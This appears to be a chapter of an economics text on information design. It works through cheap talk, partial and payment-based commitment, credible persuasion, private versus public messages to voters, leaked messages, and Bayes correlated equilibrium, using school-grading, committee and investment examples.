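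Cheap talk can still convey information when the two parties' interests partly agree. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gave the standard model. Suppose a school advises a college on how advanced a course a student should take. The student's ability ω is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the college chooses a course level a. The college's loss is (a − ω)², so it wants the level to match the ability. The school's loss is (a − ω − b)², so it wants a level higher by a fixed bias b.

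The college can't believe an exact report, because the school would add b to the student's true ability. In equilibrium, the school reports only which of several intervals contains the student's ability, and the college chooses the midpoint of that interval. When the ability is at the boundary between two intervals, the school must be indifferent between the two reports, so its ideal level, the boundary plus b, must lie halfway between the two midpoints. Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it.

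If there are N intervals and the lowest has length L, their total length is

N L + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

Since L must be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. For b = 0.04, this expression is 0.96 with four intervals and 1.6 with five, so the school can use at most four. The lowest has length 0.01, and the others have lengths 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49.

| Student's ability | Course level the college chooses |
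|---|---|
| 0 to 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 to 0.18 | 0.095 |
| 0.18 to 0.51 | 0.345 |
| 0.51 to 1 | 0.755 |

For example, a school with a student at 0.51 would like a level of 0.55. Both 0.345 and 0.755 are 0.205 away from that, so the school is indifferent between the two reports. Reports about able students have to be vague because the school always wants to overstate ability. If the top interval were any shorter, the school would also report that students just below it were in it.

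Lecture slides from Columbia University give the general theorem that an equilibrium exists for every number of intervals from one up to the maximum. With one interval, the college ignores the school, and this is the only equilibrium once b reaches 0.25.

With four intervals, the college's average loss is 0.013, compared with 0.083 if it learns nothing. The school's average loss is 0.015. If the school could commit, it would reveal every student's exact ability, which would reduce its loss to b², or 0.0016, and the college's to zero. Commitment would therefore benefit both, whereas the employer in the hiring example gains nothing from it.

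### Senders who care only about the action

The school in the hiring example wants every student hired, regardless of ability. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, study such senders, who care only about what the receiver does. A sender like this will use two messages only if both bring him the same payoff, since otherwise he would always send the better one.

The school can still sometimes persuade the employer under this condition. Suppose each student is equally likely to be suited to engineering or to sales, and the employer hires someone for a job only if the probability that it suits him is at least 0.7. Without information, she hires nobody. If the school values the two jobs equally, it has no reason to lie about which one suits a student, and she hires everyone.

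Suppose instead that the school values an engineering placement at 2 and a sales placement at 1. The employer can no longer trust the school to report honestly, because if she did, it would recommend every student for engineering. The school can solve this by making its engineering recommendation less informative. It recommends all the students suited to engineering and three in seven of those suited to sales, so a recommended student is suited to engineering with probability 0.7. The employer is then indifferent between hiring and not hiring a recommended student, and in equilibrium she hires half of them. An engineering recommendation is now worth 1 to the school on average, the same as a sales recommendation, so the school has no reason to prefer either.

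The school's average payoff is 1 per student, compared with 12/7 if it could commit. On a graph of the school's payoff against the employer's belief, commitment lets the school join any two points with a straight line, whereas with cheap talk the line has to be horizontal. Lipnowski and Ravid show that the sender's best payoff from cheap talk is the value of the quasiconcave envelope at the prior. With two states, this envelope is the lowest curve on or above the payoff curve that never falls and then rises again.

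The school's exact indifference is a weak point. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (Barton, 2024) adds small private quirks to the sender's preferences and finds that persuasion is almost always impossible if those quirks are unrelated to the receiver's preferences. A school that secretly has a slight preference for engineering firms would recommend every student for engineering, so its recommendation would reveal only its own taste. But persuasion still works if the school instead gains slightly when a job suits the student, because it then strictly prefers to recommend the real engineers for engineering.

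### A policy that binds only some of the time

Many schools fall between full commitment and cheap talk. Suppose a school announces a grading policy that binds with probability χ. Otherwise, the school can give any grade, and the employer can't tell whether the policy was binding.

Whenever the school is free to choose, it gives the top grade. Suppose the announced policy gives the top grade to all strong students and to a fraction x of weak ones. A weak student then gets it with probability χx + (1 − χ), and the employer hires students with top grades only if this is at most 3/7. The school therefore has to choose

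x ≤ 1 − 4/(7χ).

The announced policy can give the top grade to at most 3/7 of weak students when χ = 1, as usual, but to at most 2/7 when χ = 0.8. In the second case, of 70 weak students, 16 get the top grade under the policy and 14 get it because the school ignored the policy. The total is still 30, so the employer still hires 60 students, including the 30 strong ones.

The employer hires 60 students at any credibility χ from 100 percent down to 4/7, or about 57 percent, though at 4/7 the announced policy has to be completely honest. If χ is any lower, more than 30 weak students get the top grade even with an honest policy, and she hires nobody.

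Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin analyze this kind of partial commitment in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (2022), for senders who care only about the receiver's action. They prove that such a sudden drop must occur at some prior and some level of χ, unless commitment is worthless to the sender at every prior. The drop rarely occurs right at χ = 1, but it would, for example, if the employer hired only students she was certain were strong. A school with full commitment could then place 30 strong students, but with χ = 0.99 it could place none, because a few weak students would also get the top grade.

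Lower credibility can also help the receiver. In their main example, a head of state wants a firm to invest, and the economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm makes a large investment if the probability of a good economy is at least 3/4, a small one if it is between 1/4 and 3/4, and none if it is lower. The head of state's payoff is 2 from a large investment, 1 from a small one and 0 from none. She has the central bank publish a report, which follows the announced method with probability χ and otherwise contains whatever she wants.

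| Chance that the bank is independent | Best report for the head of state | Average investment | Firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaves the firm at 3/4 or 1/4 | 3/2 | 1/4 |
| 2/3 | Reveals the state of the economy when the bank is independent | 4/3 | 1/3 |
| Below 2/3 | Reveals nothing | 1 | 1/4 |

With a fully independent bank, the head of state never proves that the economy is bad, because a firm that still sees a 1/4 chance of a good economy makes a small investment. When the chance of independence is 2/3, the firm discounts good news, so she has to make the official report fully accurate. The firm then sometimes learns for certain that the economy is bad, and saves its money. Lipnowski and colleagues call this productive mistrust. It can't happen in the hiring example, because a lower grade already proves that a student is weak, so the school has no further bad news to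 reveal.

In *Bayesian persuasion under partial commitment*, Min (2021) also lets the sender's payoff depend on the state. According to Lipnowski and colleagues, he shows that a higher chance of commitment never hurts the sender. In Crawford and Sobel's example with a uniform state and quadratic losses, some chance of commitment strictly helps both parties.

### Where commitment may come from

A law can provide commitment, as it does for the prosecutor, but he might still order further tests in secret. A drug company might publish the trial it announced, but also run others privately and reveal only those that turn out well. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who can do this when the receiver doesn't know how many extra experiments he can run. If the receiver is uncertain enough about the number and the sender could gain from extra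 experiments after his optimal one, no equilibrium gives him the commitment payoff.

The school's policy passes this test. Students with the top grade already get jobs, and students with the lower grade are certainly weak, so further testing can't help either group. The central bank's best report under full independence fails the test. After bad news, there is still a 1/4 chance that the economy is good, so the head of state would want to order another study and publish it if it was favorable. When a company runs trials, a public register that lists every trial before it starts and requires its results would remove this opportunity. The company could benefit too, because regulators would then trust its announced trial.

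*Signaling with Commitment* (Boleslavsky and Shadmehr, 2023) lists other possible sources of commitment, including formal contracts and algorithms. It also cites arguments that even an autocrat can commit to a policy by choosing who staffs an institution. A school might similarly hand its grading to outside examiners who don't care how many students find jobs.

#### Reputation and repetition

A school that places students every year may keep its word to protect its reputation. Suppose it tries to place one student a year, each with a new employer, and everyone later learns how able the student was. If the school ever gets a weak student hired, no employer trusts it again. Honest grading earns it 0.3 placements a year on average. Cheating once gains one placement now and loses 0.3 in every future year. If the school values each year's placements at a fraction δ of the previous year's, it stays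 honest when 0.3δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1, that is, when δ is at least 10/13, or about 0.77.

Reputation of this kind can't raise the school's placement rate from 30 percent to 60. The 60 percent policy randomly gives some weak students the top grade and others the lower one, and the school will follow it only if it is indifferent between giving a weak student either grade. A top grade for a weak student must therefore reduce future placements by as much as it adds today. Placing weak students then adds nothing to the school's long-run payoff, which stays at 0.3 or below.

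Less detailed feedback can help the school. If employers learn only whether weak students outnumbered strong ones among those who got the top grade in a large class, the school can give that grade to some weak students without being penalized for each one. James Best and Daniel Quigley, whose work Lin and Liu describe, study how coarse feedback about past states can substitute for commitment.

#### Payments

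A shop that offers a refund on defective goods makes its recommendations easier to believe. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) studies promises like this. The sender can say whatever he likes, but he commits to payments that depend on the receiver's action and on the state, which someone later verifies.

If the school had to pay a large fine whenever an employer hired a weak student, it would grade honestly and 30 students would find jobs. It can do better by announcing a lottery in which the fine applies to each student with probability 4/7, and only the school sees the draw. The school then gives a weak student the top grade only when the fine doesn't apply. Three in seven weak students therefore get the top grade, and the employer hires 60 students out of 100. The school never pays the fine, because no weak student is hired when it applies.

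Geffner proves that private lotteries of this kind always let the sender reach the Bayesian persuasion payoff, even if nobody receives the money he gives up. The method requires someone to verify the student's ability later and enforce the fine. If both parties can promise payments and they choose their promises simultaneously, their combined payoff can be lower than in any equilibrium without payments.

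#### Checking only how often each message appears

Employers may know what share of a school's students get each grade even if they can't see how the school decides who gets which. In Lin and Liu's model, the receiver (here, the employer) can check only these overall frequencies. A policy is credible if the sender (the school) can't gain by changing it in a way that keeps those frequencies the same.

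Their school gains 2 from placing a strong student and 1 from placing a weak one. Suppose it announces the 60 percent policy. It can't give everyone the top grade, because employers would notice. It could give a weak student the top grade in place of a strong one, but it would then gain 1 and lose 2. The policy is therefore credible, and the school does as well as it would with full commitment. If the school cared only about the number of students hired, the swap wouldn't change its payoff, so any policy would be credible.

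A used-car seller with the same frequencies can't persuade anyone. Suppose 30 percent of her cars are good, and buyers want a car only if it is at least 50 percent likely to be good. She gets 2 from any sale, 1 from keeping a good car and nothing from keeping a bad one. With full commitment, she would use the school's policy and sell 60 of every 100 cars. If buyers can see only that 60 cars pass, she would rather fail all 30 good cars and pass 60 of the 70 bad ones, because she would sell just as many cars and keep the good ones.

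The same problem affects every policy that would sell any cars. At least one good car would be sold and at least one bad car would not, so the seller could gain by swapping the two cars' labels. Buyers expect this and buy nothing. Unlike the seller, who gains less from selling a better car, the school gains more from placing a better student, as the employer does.

Lin and Liu show that, in general, a policy is credible exactly when no rearrangement of the outcomes across states would raise the sender's total payoff. They also apply the idea to a market with competing buyers, where a seller with full commitment would reveal everything, but one whose buyers see only the frequencies cannot credibly reveal anything useful.

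*Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* gives a reason to model the receiver's checks this way. If a sender and receiver talk repeatedly and the receiver never learns past states, she can look only for unusual patterns in the messages. When the states are independent across periods, the sender can deviate undetected exactly when the deviation leaves the message frequencies unchanged.

### Fair grading and the value of commitment

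Some schools do commit to grade frequencies. Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, give two examples from the University of Chicago. The law school fixes the share of students who get grades in each narrow range, and the business school caps the average grade in each course at B+. Kamenica and Lin argue that a school that benefits from such a rule would ideally grade unfairly.

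They call grading fair if students who are alike in every way that matters to the school or the employer always get the same grade. The 60 percent policy is unfair, since 30 of the 70 equally weak students get the top grade. Instead of tossing a coin, the school could choose those 30 by their birthdays, or by anything else that has nothing to do with the job.

With finitely many states and actions, Kamenica and Lin prove that for almost all preferences, a sender values commitment exactly when his best committed policy involves this kind of randomness. Suppose a school's best policy is fair. The employer then almost always strictly prefers one action after each grade. If the school wanted to give some type of student a different grade, it could do so for a small fraction of them without changing her response to any grade. That would improve on the best policy, which is impossible. The school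 therefore never wants to change a grade and would follow the same policy without commitment.

Conversely, suppose the school can do as well with cheap talk as with commitment. Without commitment, it gives each student whichever grade leads to the outcome it likes most. It almost always has a single favorite outcome for each type of student, so students of the same type get the same treatment. (Kamenica and Lin also show that the employer almost never randomizes in such a case.)

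Being able to commit would still help the school in the hiring example if unfair grading were banned. It would grade honestly and place 30 students instead of none.

The theorem is also useful in practice because finding the best committed policy is a linear program, while finding the best cheap-talk equilibrium can be computationally very hard. An economist can solve the linear program and check whether any solution is a policy without randomness.

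A grade cap does not prove that a school would like to grade unfairly. Kamenica and Lin treat the school and its professors as one agent, but a school may impose a cap because its professors give high grades to avoid complaints. A cap may also help employers agree on what a grade means. Their model also takes students' abilities as given, although grading policies affect how hard students work.

Kamenica and Lin then ask how often commitment has no value. They treat every payoff as an independent random number between 0 and 1. If the receiver has |A| actions, commitment has no value for at least 1/|A|^|A| of possible preferences, whatever the prior. The share approaches this lower bound as the number of states grows. The bound is 1/4 for two actions, 1/27 for three and 1/256 for four.

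The formula comes from the case where the sender can get his favorite action in every state just by asking for it. He groups the states by his favorite action and tells the receiver which group contains the true state. With random payoffs, the probability that she also prefers the requested action is 1/|A| for each of the |A| groups. With many states, commitment is almost never worthless in any other case.

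These fractions show that commitment is worthless too often for it to be a rare coincidence. They are a poor guide to how often this happens in practice, though, because random payoffs almost never produce a school that wants every student hired. Commitment can also be worthless to a sender whose interests are very different from the receiver's. For example, if 70 percent of the students were strong, the employer would hire everyone without any information, and the school would have no use for commitment or grades.

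## A politician, a group of voters, and public or private messages

A sender who faces one receiver chooses only how much to reveal, but one who needs several people's support can also choose whether to send everyone the same message (a public message) or each person her own (private messages).

*Persuading Strategic Voters* (Kerman, Herings and Karos, 2020) compares public and private messages using an example. A government wants a three-member committee to ban cars on certain days, whether or not the ban would benefit society. The ban needs two votes. Each member initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it would benefit society, and votes yes if she thinks the chance is at least 50 percent. For now, suppose that each member cares only about whether her own vote is correct. The government commits in advance to how it will inform the members.

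Because the members are alike, a public message persuades all of them or none, so the government's problem and its solution are the same as the prosecutor's. The government's best public study supports the ban whenever it is beneficial and three times in seven when it is harmful, so the ban passes 60 percent of the time.

The government can get more proposals passed with private messages than with public ones. Of 100 such proposals, 30 are beneficial and 70 are harmful. A member obeys a yes message only if she gets one for at most 30 of the harmful proposals, so the three members together cast at most 90 yes votes for harmful proposals. With public messages, all three members vote yes on each harmful proposal that passes, so only 30 pass. But a proposal needs only two votes. With private messages, the government can send a yes message to just two members for each harmful proposal, so 45 can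 pass.

When the ban is beneficial, the government therefore sends all three members a yes message. When it is harmful, then with probability 9/14 the government sends a yes to two members chosen at random and a no to the third, and otherwise it sends all three a no. Each member gets a yes message for 30 harmful proposals, two thirds of the 45 that pass, so she is still willing to follow it. The ban now passes 75 percent of the time.

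| Information | Proposals passed per 100 | Correct committee decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 |
| Full | 30 | 100 |
| Best public message | 60 | 70 |
| Three independent private messages | 58 | 72 |
| Best private messages | 75 | 55 |

With the government's best private messages, each member still votes correctly 70 times in 100, as they would with no information. The committee is correct less often than its members because the government arranges the messages so that members make mistakes in pairs, on the same proposal. If the government instead ran three independent studies, each with the public study's error rates, about 29 of the 90 mistaken votes would go to proposals that no other member supported, so those votes would have no effect.

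In general, if k of n members must vote yes and the prior is μ₀, the proposal passes under the best private messages with probability μ₀(n + k)/k, capped at 1. In the example, this probability approaches 90 percent under simple majority as the electorate grows. Under unanimity it is 60 percent, the same as with a public message.

### When voters ask whether their vote matters

Now suppose the members care about the committee's decision. A member's vote then matters only if the other two disagree with each other. If she gets a yes message under the private scheme and the ban is beneficial, the other two also got yes messages, so the ban passes without her vote. If it is harmful, exactly one of them did, so her vote decides the outcome.

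If the others follow their messages, a member with a yes message should therefore vote no. Her no vote does no damage if the ban is beneficial and blocks the ban if it is harmful, so it raises the chance of a correct decision from one half to certainty. Every member can work this out, so the scheme fails. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer called this kind of problem the swing voter's curse.

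A public message avoids the curse because the members all vote the same way, so no single vote is decisive. But for the same reason, it is also an equilibrium for them all to vote yes whatever the message is, since nobody could gain by switching. Kerman, Herings and Karos (2023), in *Persuading Sincere and Strategic Voters*, point out that this equilibrium is the best one for the sender and call it unappealing. They look instead for schemes under which it is an equilibrium for each member to vote for the option that member thinks is better.

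The best such scheme persuades one more voter than the government needs, so that nobody is decisive. In a committee of three, that means persuading everyone, so only 60 percent of proposals pass, as with a public message. With five voters and a majority of three, the government has 150 mistaken votes to use. Using three for each harmful proposal it passes would let 80 percent of all proposals through, but the curse rules this out. Using four lets 67.5 percent through, which is still more than with a public message. In a large electorate, needing one extra vote per proposal barely reduces the share that passes.

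However, this solution can fail if voters sometimes vote the wrong way by mistake. With five voters, four get a yes message about a harmful proposal, so one mistake by another voter can make one of their votes decisive. All five get a yes message about a beneficial proposal, so it takes two mistakes. If each voter makes a mistake 1 percent of the time, someone with a yes message is about 50 times as likely to be decisive when the proposal is harmful, so she should vote no. Public messages still work despite such mistakes because a yes message goes to all five voters whether the proposal is harmful or beneficial.

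The curse is also less of a problem for the sender when voters want different things. *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (2020) has an example with seven voters and three states, which we can take to be equally likely. One voter always supports the sender's candidate. The other six form three pairs, each with its own state. Voters in a pair gain 1/2 if the candidate wins when their state is the true one, and lose 1 if the candidate wins in either of the other two. They support the candidate only if they think their own state is at least two thirds likely. A public message can never persuade more than one pair, so the candidate gets at most three votes and always loses.

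With private messages, the candidate always wins. In each state, the sender gives a yes message to the permanent supporter, the pair that gains, and one of the other four voters, chosen at random. Each voter in a pair then gets a yes message every time in the state where her pair gains and a quarter of the time in each of the others, so when she gets one, she expects to break even if the candidate wins. The candidate gets exactly four votes in every state, so each voter with a yes message is always decisive and learns nothing from being so. The scheme therefore works on strategic voters too.

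In *Pivotal persuasion*, Chan, Gupta and colleagues (2019) study voters who differ in how much of a burden it is to vote for the sender's proposal. Private messages again help the sender, and voters with a smaller burden are more likely to support the proposal when it is the wrong choice. But Chan and colleagues find that the proposal cannot pass with certainty if no voter, deciding alone, would approve it without being persuaded.

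#### Large elections

In a large election, voters usually have some information of their own. Under a modern version of the Condorcet jury theorem, a large majority election almost always produces the result voters would choose if they knew the state, even if each knows very little. Heese and Lauermann (2025), in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, study a sender who gives voters more information. Public messages and independent private messages do not change the outcome. But with correlated private messages, there is an equilibrium in which the sender gets whatever outcome he wants, even the opposite of the one informed voters would choose.

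To reverse the outcome, the sender usually tells everyone the truth. With a small probability, he instead gives almost everyone an uninformative message and tells a few people the opposite of the truth. A voter who is told that a proposal is good knows that her vote matters only if the election is close. In this equilibrium, a close election means that most people probably got the uninformative message, in which case hers is false, so she votes no. As a result, when everyone has received the truth, most voters who care about the state vote the opposite of how they would if they were sure of it.

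Heese and Lauermann show that the same messages work for any prior and any distribution of voters' preferences, and that the sender needs almost no commitment. Their examples still work when a large share of voters simply follow their beliefs, and in an earlier version of the paper they find the method effective in committees of only 15. The theorem shows that such an equilibrium exists, but not that voters would reach it. They would have to vote against a message that is nearly always true, because of what the message would mean in a rare case.

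### Public messages to voters who disagree

A politician who can use only public messages can still exploit disagreement among voters. In *Persuading Voters*, Alonso and Câmara (2016) study a politician who designs a pilot test of a proposal, knowing that all the voters will see the results. In their first example, one of three voters gains 1.1 from the proposal and the other two each lose 1. Each voter is equally likely to be the winner. With no information, all three reject the proposal. If they learn who wins, the two losers reject it.

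The politician's best test publicly identifies one of the losers. The other two then have an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1, so they vote yes. The proposal always passes, and every voter loses 0.3 on average.

This can happen even if the voters would all agree once they knew the state. Suppose a project has a 30 percent chance of succeeding, a 35 percent chance of going over budget, and a 35 percent chance of finishing late. Every voter gains 1 if it succeeds. If it goes over budget, voter A loses 3 and voter B loses 1. If it finishes late, A loses 1 and B loses 3. Voter C loses only 0.5 in either case. All three would approve the project if they knew it would succeed and reject it if they knew it would fail. With no information, they all reject it.

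Under majority rule, the politician's test rules out one kind of failure at a time. Half of the successes get the same test result as an equal number of late projects, and A and C approve all of them. The other half get the same result as an equal number of over-budget projects, and B and C approve all of those.

| Voting rule | Projects approved per 100 | A's total payoff | B's total payoff | C's total payoff |
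|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 60 | −30 | −30 | 15 |
| Unanimity | 45 | 0 | 0 | 22.5 |

Alonso and Câmara prove that under simple majority rule, the politician's test never makes a majority of voters better off. If it did, he could make the test slightly less informative and pass the proposal more often while keeping their votes. Under unanimity rule, the test makes no voter worse off, because every voter can veto the proposal.

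In the project example, all three voters prefer unanimity because it forces the politician to run a more informative test. Alonso and Câmara show that no voter prefers a weaker rule to unanimity if the voters rank the states in the same order and would agree on the decision in every state. A and B rank the two failures differently, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the result here. When voters really disagree, unanimity can also block a proposal that most of them would rightly approve.

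The voters would do better still if they could promise to reject any proposal that hasn't had a fully informative test. But after a fairly informative test, a majority may want to break that promise, and it would be hard to prove in court that the test was too vague. Alonso and Câmara argue that a voting rule is easier to enforce.

### How the sender's goal determines the best messages

Outside elections, a sender may care about more than whether support reaches a threshold. In *Private Bayesian persuasion* (2019), Arieli and Babichenko consider a seller who wants a group of people to adopt a product. They focus on the case where no person's payoff depends on the others' choices. How the seller should correlate the messages depends on how much each extra adopter is worth to the seller.

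A goal is supermodular if another supporter is worth at least as much when the sender already has more supporters, and submodular if another supporter is worth no more. The goal is additive if each supporter's value doesn't depend on the others. The three committee members, with their 90 possible mistaken votes, illustrate the difference.

| What the sender needs | Best use of the mistaken votes | Result per 100 proposals |
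|---|---|---|
| All three votes (supermodular) | All three on the same proposals | 60 pass |
| Two votes (neither) | In pairs | 75 pass |
| One vote (submodular) | Spread over as many proposals as possible | 100 pass |
| As many votes as possible (additive) | Any pattern | 180 yes votes |

Arieli and Babichenko show that a sender with a supermodular goal should correlate the yes messages as much as possible. If the receivers are alike, he can use a public message. *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions* (2023) shows that symmetric problems with supermodular goals reduce to persuading a single receiver, for any number of receivers and states. If some receivers are harder to persuade than others, the hardest to persuade should get a yes message in the bad state only when everyone else does.

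With an additive goal, the sender can treat each receiver separately, so independent messages are as good as any. If he needs only one vote, independent messages do worse than the best scheme because some mistaken votes overlap, but 87 of the 100 proposals still pass. In *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities* (2016), Dughmi and Xu prove that with two states and a submodular goal under which extra supporters never hurt, independent messages give the sender at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best payoff possible with private messages. He can choose these messages without knowing which submodular goal he has.

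### Why good public messages are harder to find

With 20 receivers, there are more than a million groups that a sender might try to persuade, so he can't list every plan. Private messages make the problem easier because a receiver's willingness to obey depends only on how often she gets a yes message in each state. The sender can therefore assign a penalty to persuading each receiver in each state, as in the dual of the single-receiver problem. He then looks for the group that gives him the highest payoff after subtracting the penalties. For a vote that needs k supporters, he can rank the voters by penalty and start with the k lowest.

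Dughmi and Xu prove that finding the best private scheme is exactly as hard as this choice of a group, up to polynomial differences in running time. The choice is easy for supermodular goals and for goals that depend only on the number of supporters. *Computational Aspects of Private Bayesian Persuasion* (2016) had already solved the second case for two states. For submodular goals, an efficient algorithm can get about 63 percent of the best payoff. Doing substantially better is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do so in every case unless P = NP.

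A public message has to persuade everyone in the chosen group at once, so the sender can't deal with their beliefs separately. Dughmi and Xu show that approximating the best public payoff within any constant factor is NP-hard, even when the sender just wants as many supporters as possible. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee the sender even 1 percent of that payoff in every case. With private messages, the sender can achieve the same goal by solving a separate single-receiver problem for each person.

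This result concerns the worst cases, which require many states. With two states, a belief is a single number between 0 and 1, and the thresholds of n receivers divide that range into at most n + 1 segments, so the sender has few cases to check. *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities* (Xu, 2019) uses the higher-dimensional version of this idea to find efficient algorithms when a key part of the problem stays small. A public message to many receivers is also equivalent to a message to one receiver who makes many yes-or-no decisions. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) uses this single-receiver version to model an AI adviser.

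### What happens when receivers share their messages

The government's 75 percent scheme works only if the committee members don't compare messages. If they do, they can infer from a single "no" message that the ban is harmful, and from three "yes" messages that it is beneficial. The ban then passes only 30 percent of the time, half as often as with the best public message. The members all want the same thing, so if they care about the committee's decision, they have good reason to compare messages.

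One leak can remove the advantage of private messages. Suppose a randomly chosen member announces her message, and all members still vote according to their own beliefs. In 15 of the 45 cases where a harmful ban would have passed, she is the one who received the "no" message, and the others switch their votes to no. The ban then passes 60 percent of the time.

Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang (2024), in *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion*, study how a sender can prepare for leaks. In their example, a seller sends private advertisements to three buyers. The first will follow a recommendation to buy even if the seller always recommends bad products. The second will follow it only if a bad product is at most half as likely to be recommended as a good one, and the third only if a bad product is at most a thousandth as likely. The seller's best scheme always recommends a good product to all three buyers.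 It recommends a bad product to the first buyer every time, to the second half the time and to the third once in a thousand times.

If the third buyer shows the others that she got no recommendation, they know the product is bad. The seller's expected payoff from a bad product falls from about 0.9 to 0.002, where each sale brings in 1 before costs. To prevent this, the seller can toss a coin for each buyer when the product is good and recommend it only on heads. A missing recommendation then no longer proves that the product is bad. The seller also has to recommend bad products only a quarter as often, which leaves a payoff of about 0.22 in the bad state. (The seller can make up most of the lost sales of good products by sometimes revealing the quality outright.)

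If each receiver might see up to k leaked messages, guaranteeing that everyone still follows their own recommendation can divide the sender's payoff by a factor that grows like 2ᵏ for supermodular goals, up to roughly the number of receivers. For submodular goals, the factor grows only in proportion to k. In some supermodular cases, private messages are no better than public ones once the number of leaks is proportional to the logarithm of the number of receivers.

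The seller can do better by accepting damage from some leaks. If one randomly chosen buyer will broadcast her message, he can choose never to recommend the product to the third buyer. That buyer's message then contains no information, and he loses very few sales of bad products. In the bad state, he keeps about two thirds of his original payoff, whereas the original scheme guarantees only one third.

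Some sharing is predictable because people see the messages of those they are connected to. *Persuasion in Networks* (2024) finds that in a voting game, public messages are best if sceptical voters who see no message vote against the sender. If these voters instead treat the lack of a message as a reason to support him, messages that travel through a network can work better. *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) shows that when a sender has several channels, each seen by some of the receivers, finding the best scheme is generally harder than when messages are all public or all private.

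## Two firms deciding whether to invest, and information design in games

Voters affect one another only through the result of the vote, but firms often affect one another's profits directly. A railway to a new port is worth more if a shipping company builds a terminal there, while a supermarket in a small town is worth less if another opens there. A government that wants firms to invest therefore has to consider what each firm learns about both the economy and the other firm's plans.

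Bergemann and Morris begin with a single firm. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. Investing pays the firm x, a number between 0 and 1, in the good state and −1 in the bad state. Staying out pays 0. With no information, the firm expects to lose money by investing, so it stays out. The government wants it to invest in either state, and commits to a rule for recommending investment.

This is the prosecutor's problem with different payoffs. The government always recommends investing in the good state and recommends it in the bad state with probability p. The firm expects x/2 − p/2 from following the recommendations, so it obeys as long as p is at most x. With x = 0.6, the government sets p to 0.6, and out of 100 cases the firm invests in all 50 good ones and 30 of the 50 bad ones. Like the judge, the firm gains nothing from the information.

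### Adding a second firm

Now suppose there are two such firms, and each gets an extra payoff ε when both invest. The government wants as much investment as possible, and counts each firm's investment separately. It still recommends investing to both firms in the good state. In the bad state, each firm gets the recommendation with probability p, and both get it with probability r. A firm that gets the recommendation is willing to follow it if

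x + ε − p + rε ≥ 0.

When x = 0.6 and ε = 0.1, this means p can be at most 0.7 + 0.1r. The government wants r to be as large as possible, so it always recommends investing to both firms or to neither. Then r equals p, and p can be as high as 7/9. Out of 18 cases, the firms invest together in all 9 good ones and in 7 of the 9 bad ones. Each firm earns 0.7 in each good case and loses 0.9 in each of the 7 bad ones, so it breaks even.

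When ε = −0.1, p can be at most 0.5 − 0.1r, so the government wants r to be zero. In the bad state, it privately recommends investment to one firm, chosen at random. A firm that gets the recommendation doesn't know whether the state is good and the other firm is investing too, or the state is bad and it is investing alone.

| Extra payoff when both invest | Recommendations in the bad state | Chance that a given firm invests in the bad state |
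|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | To both firms or neither | 7/9 (78%) |
| 0.1 | To both as rarely as possible | 3/4 (75%) |
| −0.1 | To both firms or neither | 5/11 (45%) |
| −0.1 | Never to both | 1/2 (50%) |

In the voting examples, the best pattern of messages depended on how many votes the sender needed. This government has no such reason to care whether the firms invest in the same cases. It coordinates the messages it sends them only because doing so makes them more willing to invest.

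A government that cares only about the firms' profits might also hide information from them. Suppose ε is 0.1, and each firm gains a further 2 whenever the other invests, perhaps because it can hire workers the other has trained. This extra gain doesn't affect either firm's decision, since neither controls the other's choice. If both firms know the state, they invest only when it is good, and each earns 1.35 on average. With the government's joint recommendations, each earns about 1.78. The firms earn more because in the bad state both are better off if both invest, even though each would prefer that only the other did. With a single receiver, full information is always best for a sender who shares her interests.

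### Bayes correlated equilibrium

The same method works for any number of players. Suppose player i already has some private information tᵢ, and π(t | ω) is the probability of each combination of private information in state ω. The designer recommends an action to each player, choosing the combination a with probability σ(a | t, ω). The recommendations satisfy obedience if, for every player i, every tᵢ, every recommended action aᵢ and every alternative bᵢ,

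Σ μ₀(ω) π(t | ω) σ(a | t, ω) [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, ω) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ, ω)] ≥ 0.

The sum runs over the states, the other players' information and their actions, a₋ᵢ. A rule σ that satisfies all these inequalities is a Bayes correlated equilibrium. Economists also use the name for the joint distribution of states and actions that the rule produces. The inequality for the two firms is a special case of this one, with "stay out" as the alternative. The main difference from the single-receiver condition is that a player now also learns something from a recommendation about what the others will do.

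Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, prove that these are exactly the outcomes that can occur in equilibrium when players have their initial information and possibly more. Every such outcome satisfies obedience for the same reason that a sender with one receiver needs only to recommend actions. Conversely, if a rule satisfies obedience, the designer can send its recommendations as messages, and following them is an equilibrium.

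If there is only one possible state, the definition reduces to the correlated equilibrium that Aumann introduced in 1974. Suppose a market is big enough for only one of two firms. A firm that enters alone earns 1, and if both enter, each loses 1. A coin toss can decide which firm enters, and neither gains by ignoring it. Each firm then earns 1/2 on average. If each instead enters independently with probability 1/2, which is also an equilibrium, they earn nothing on average. Each firm learns from the coin toss what the other will do, though it learns nothing about payoffs.

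When there are many states but only one player, and she has no information of her own, the definition gives Kamenica and Gentzkow's problem. Earlier versions of correlated equilibrium for games with uncertain payoffs usually let the mediator use only what the players collectively knew. In a Bayes correlated equilibrium, the recommendations can also depend on facts that no player knows.

#### When players already know something

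Giving the players more initial information adds obedience conditions, so it can shrink the set of possible outcomes but never enlarge it. Suppose the single firm with x = 0.6 has its own forecast, which is right with probability q in either state. If q is below 0.625, a good forecast alone would not persuade the firm to invest, and the government can still get it to invest in up to 60 percent of bad cases. If q is 0.75, the limit falls to 40 percent.

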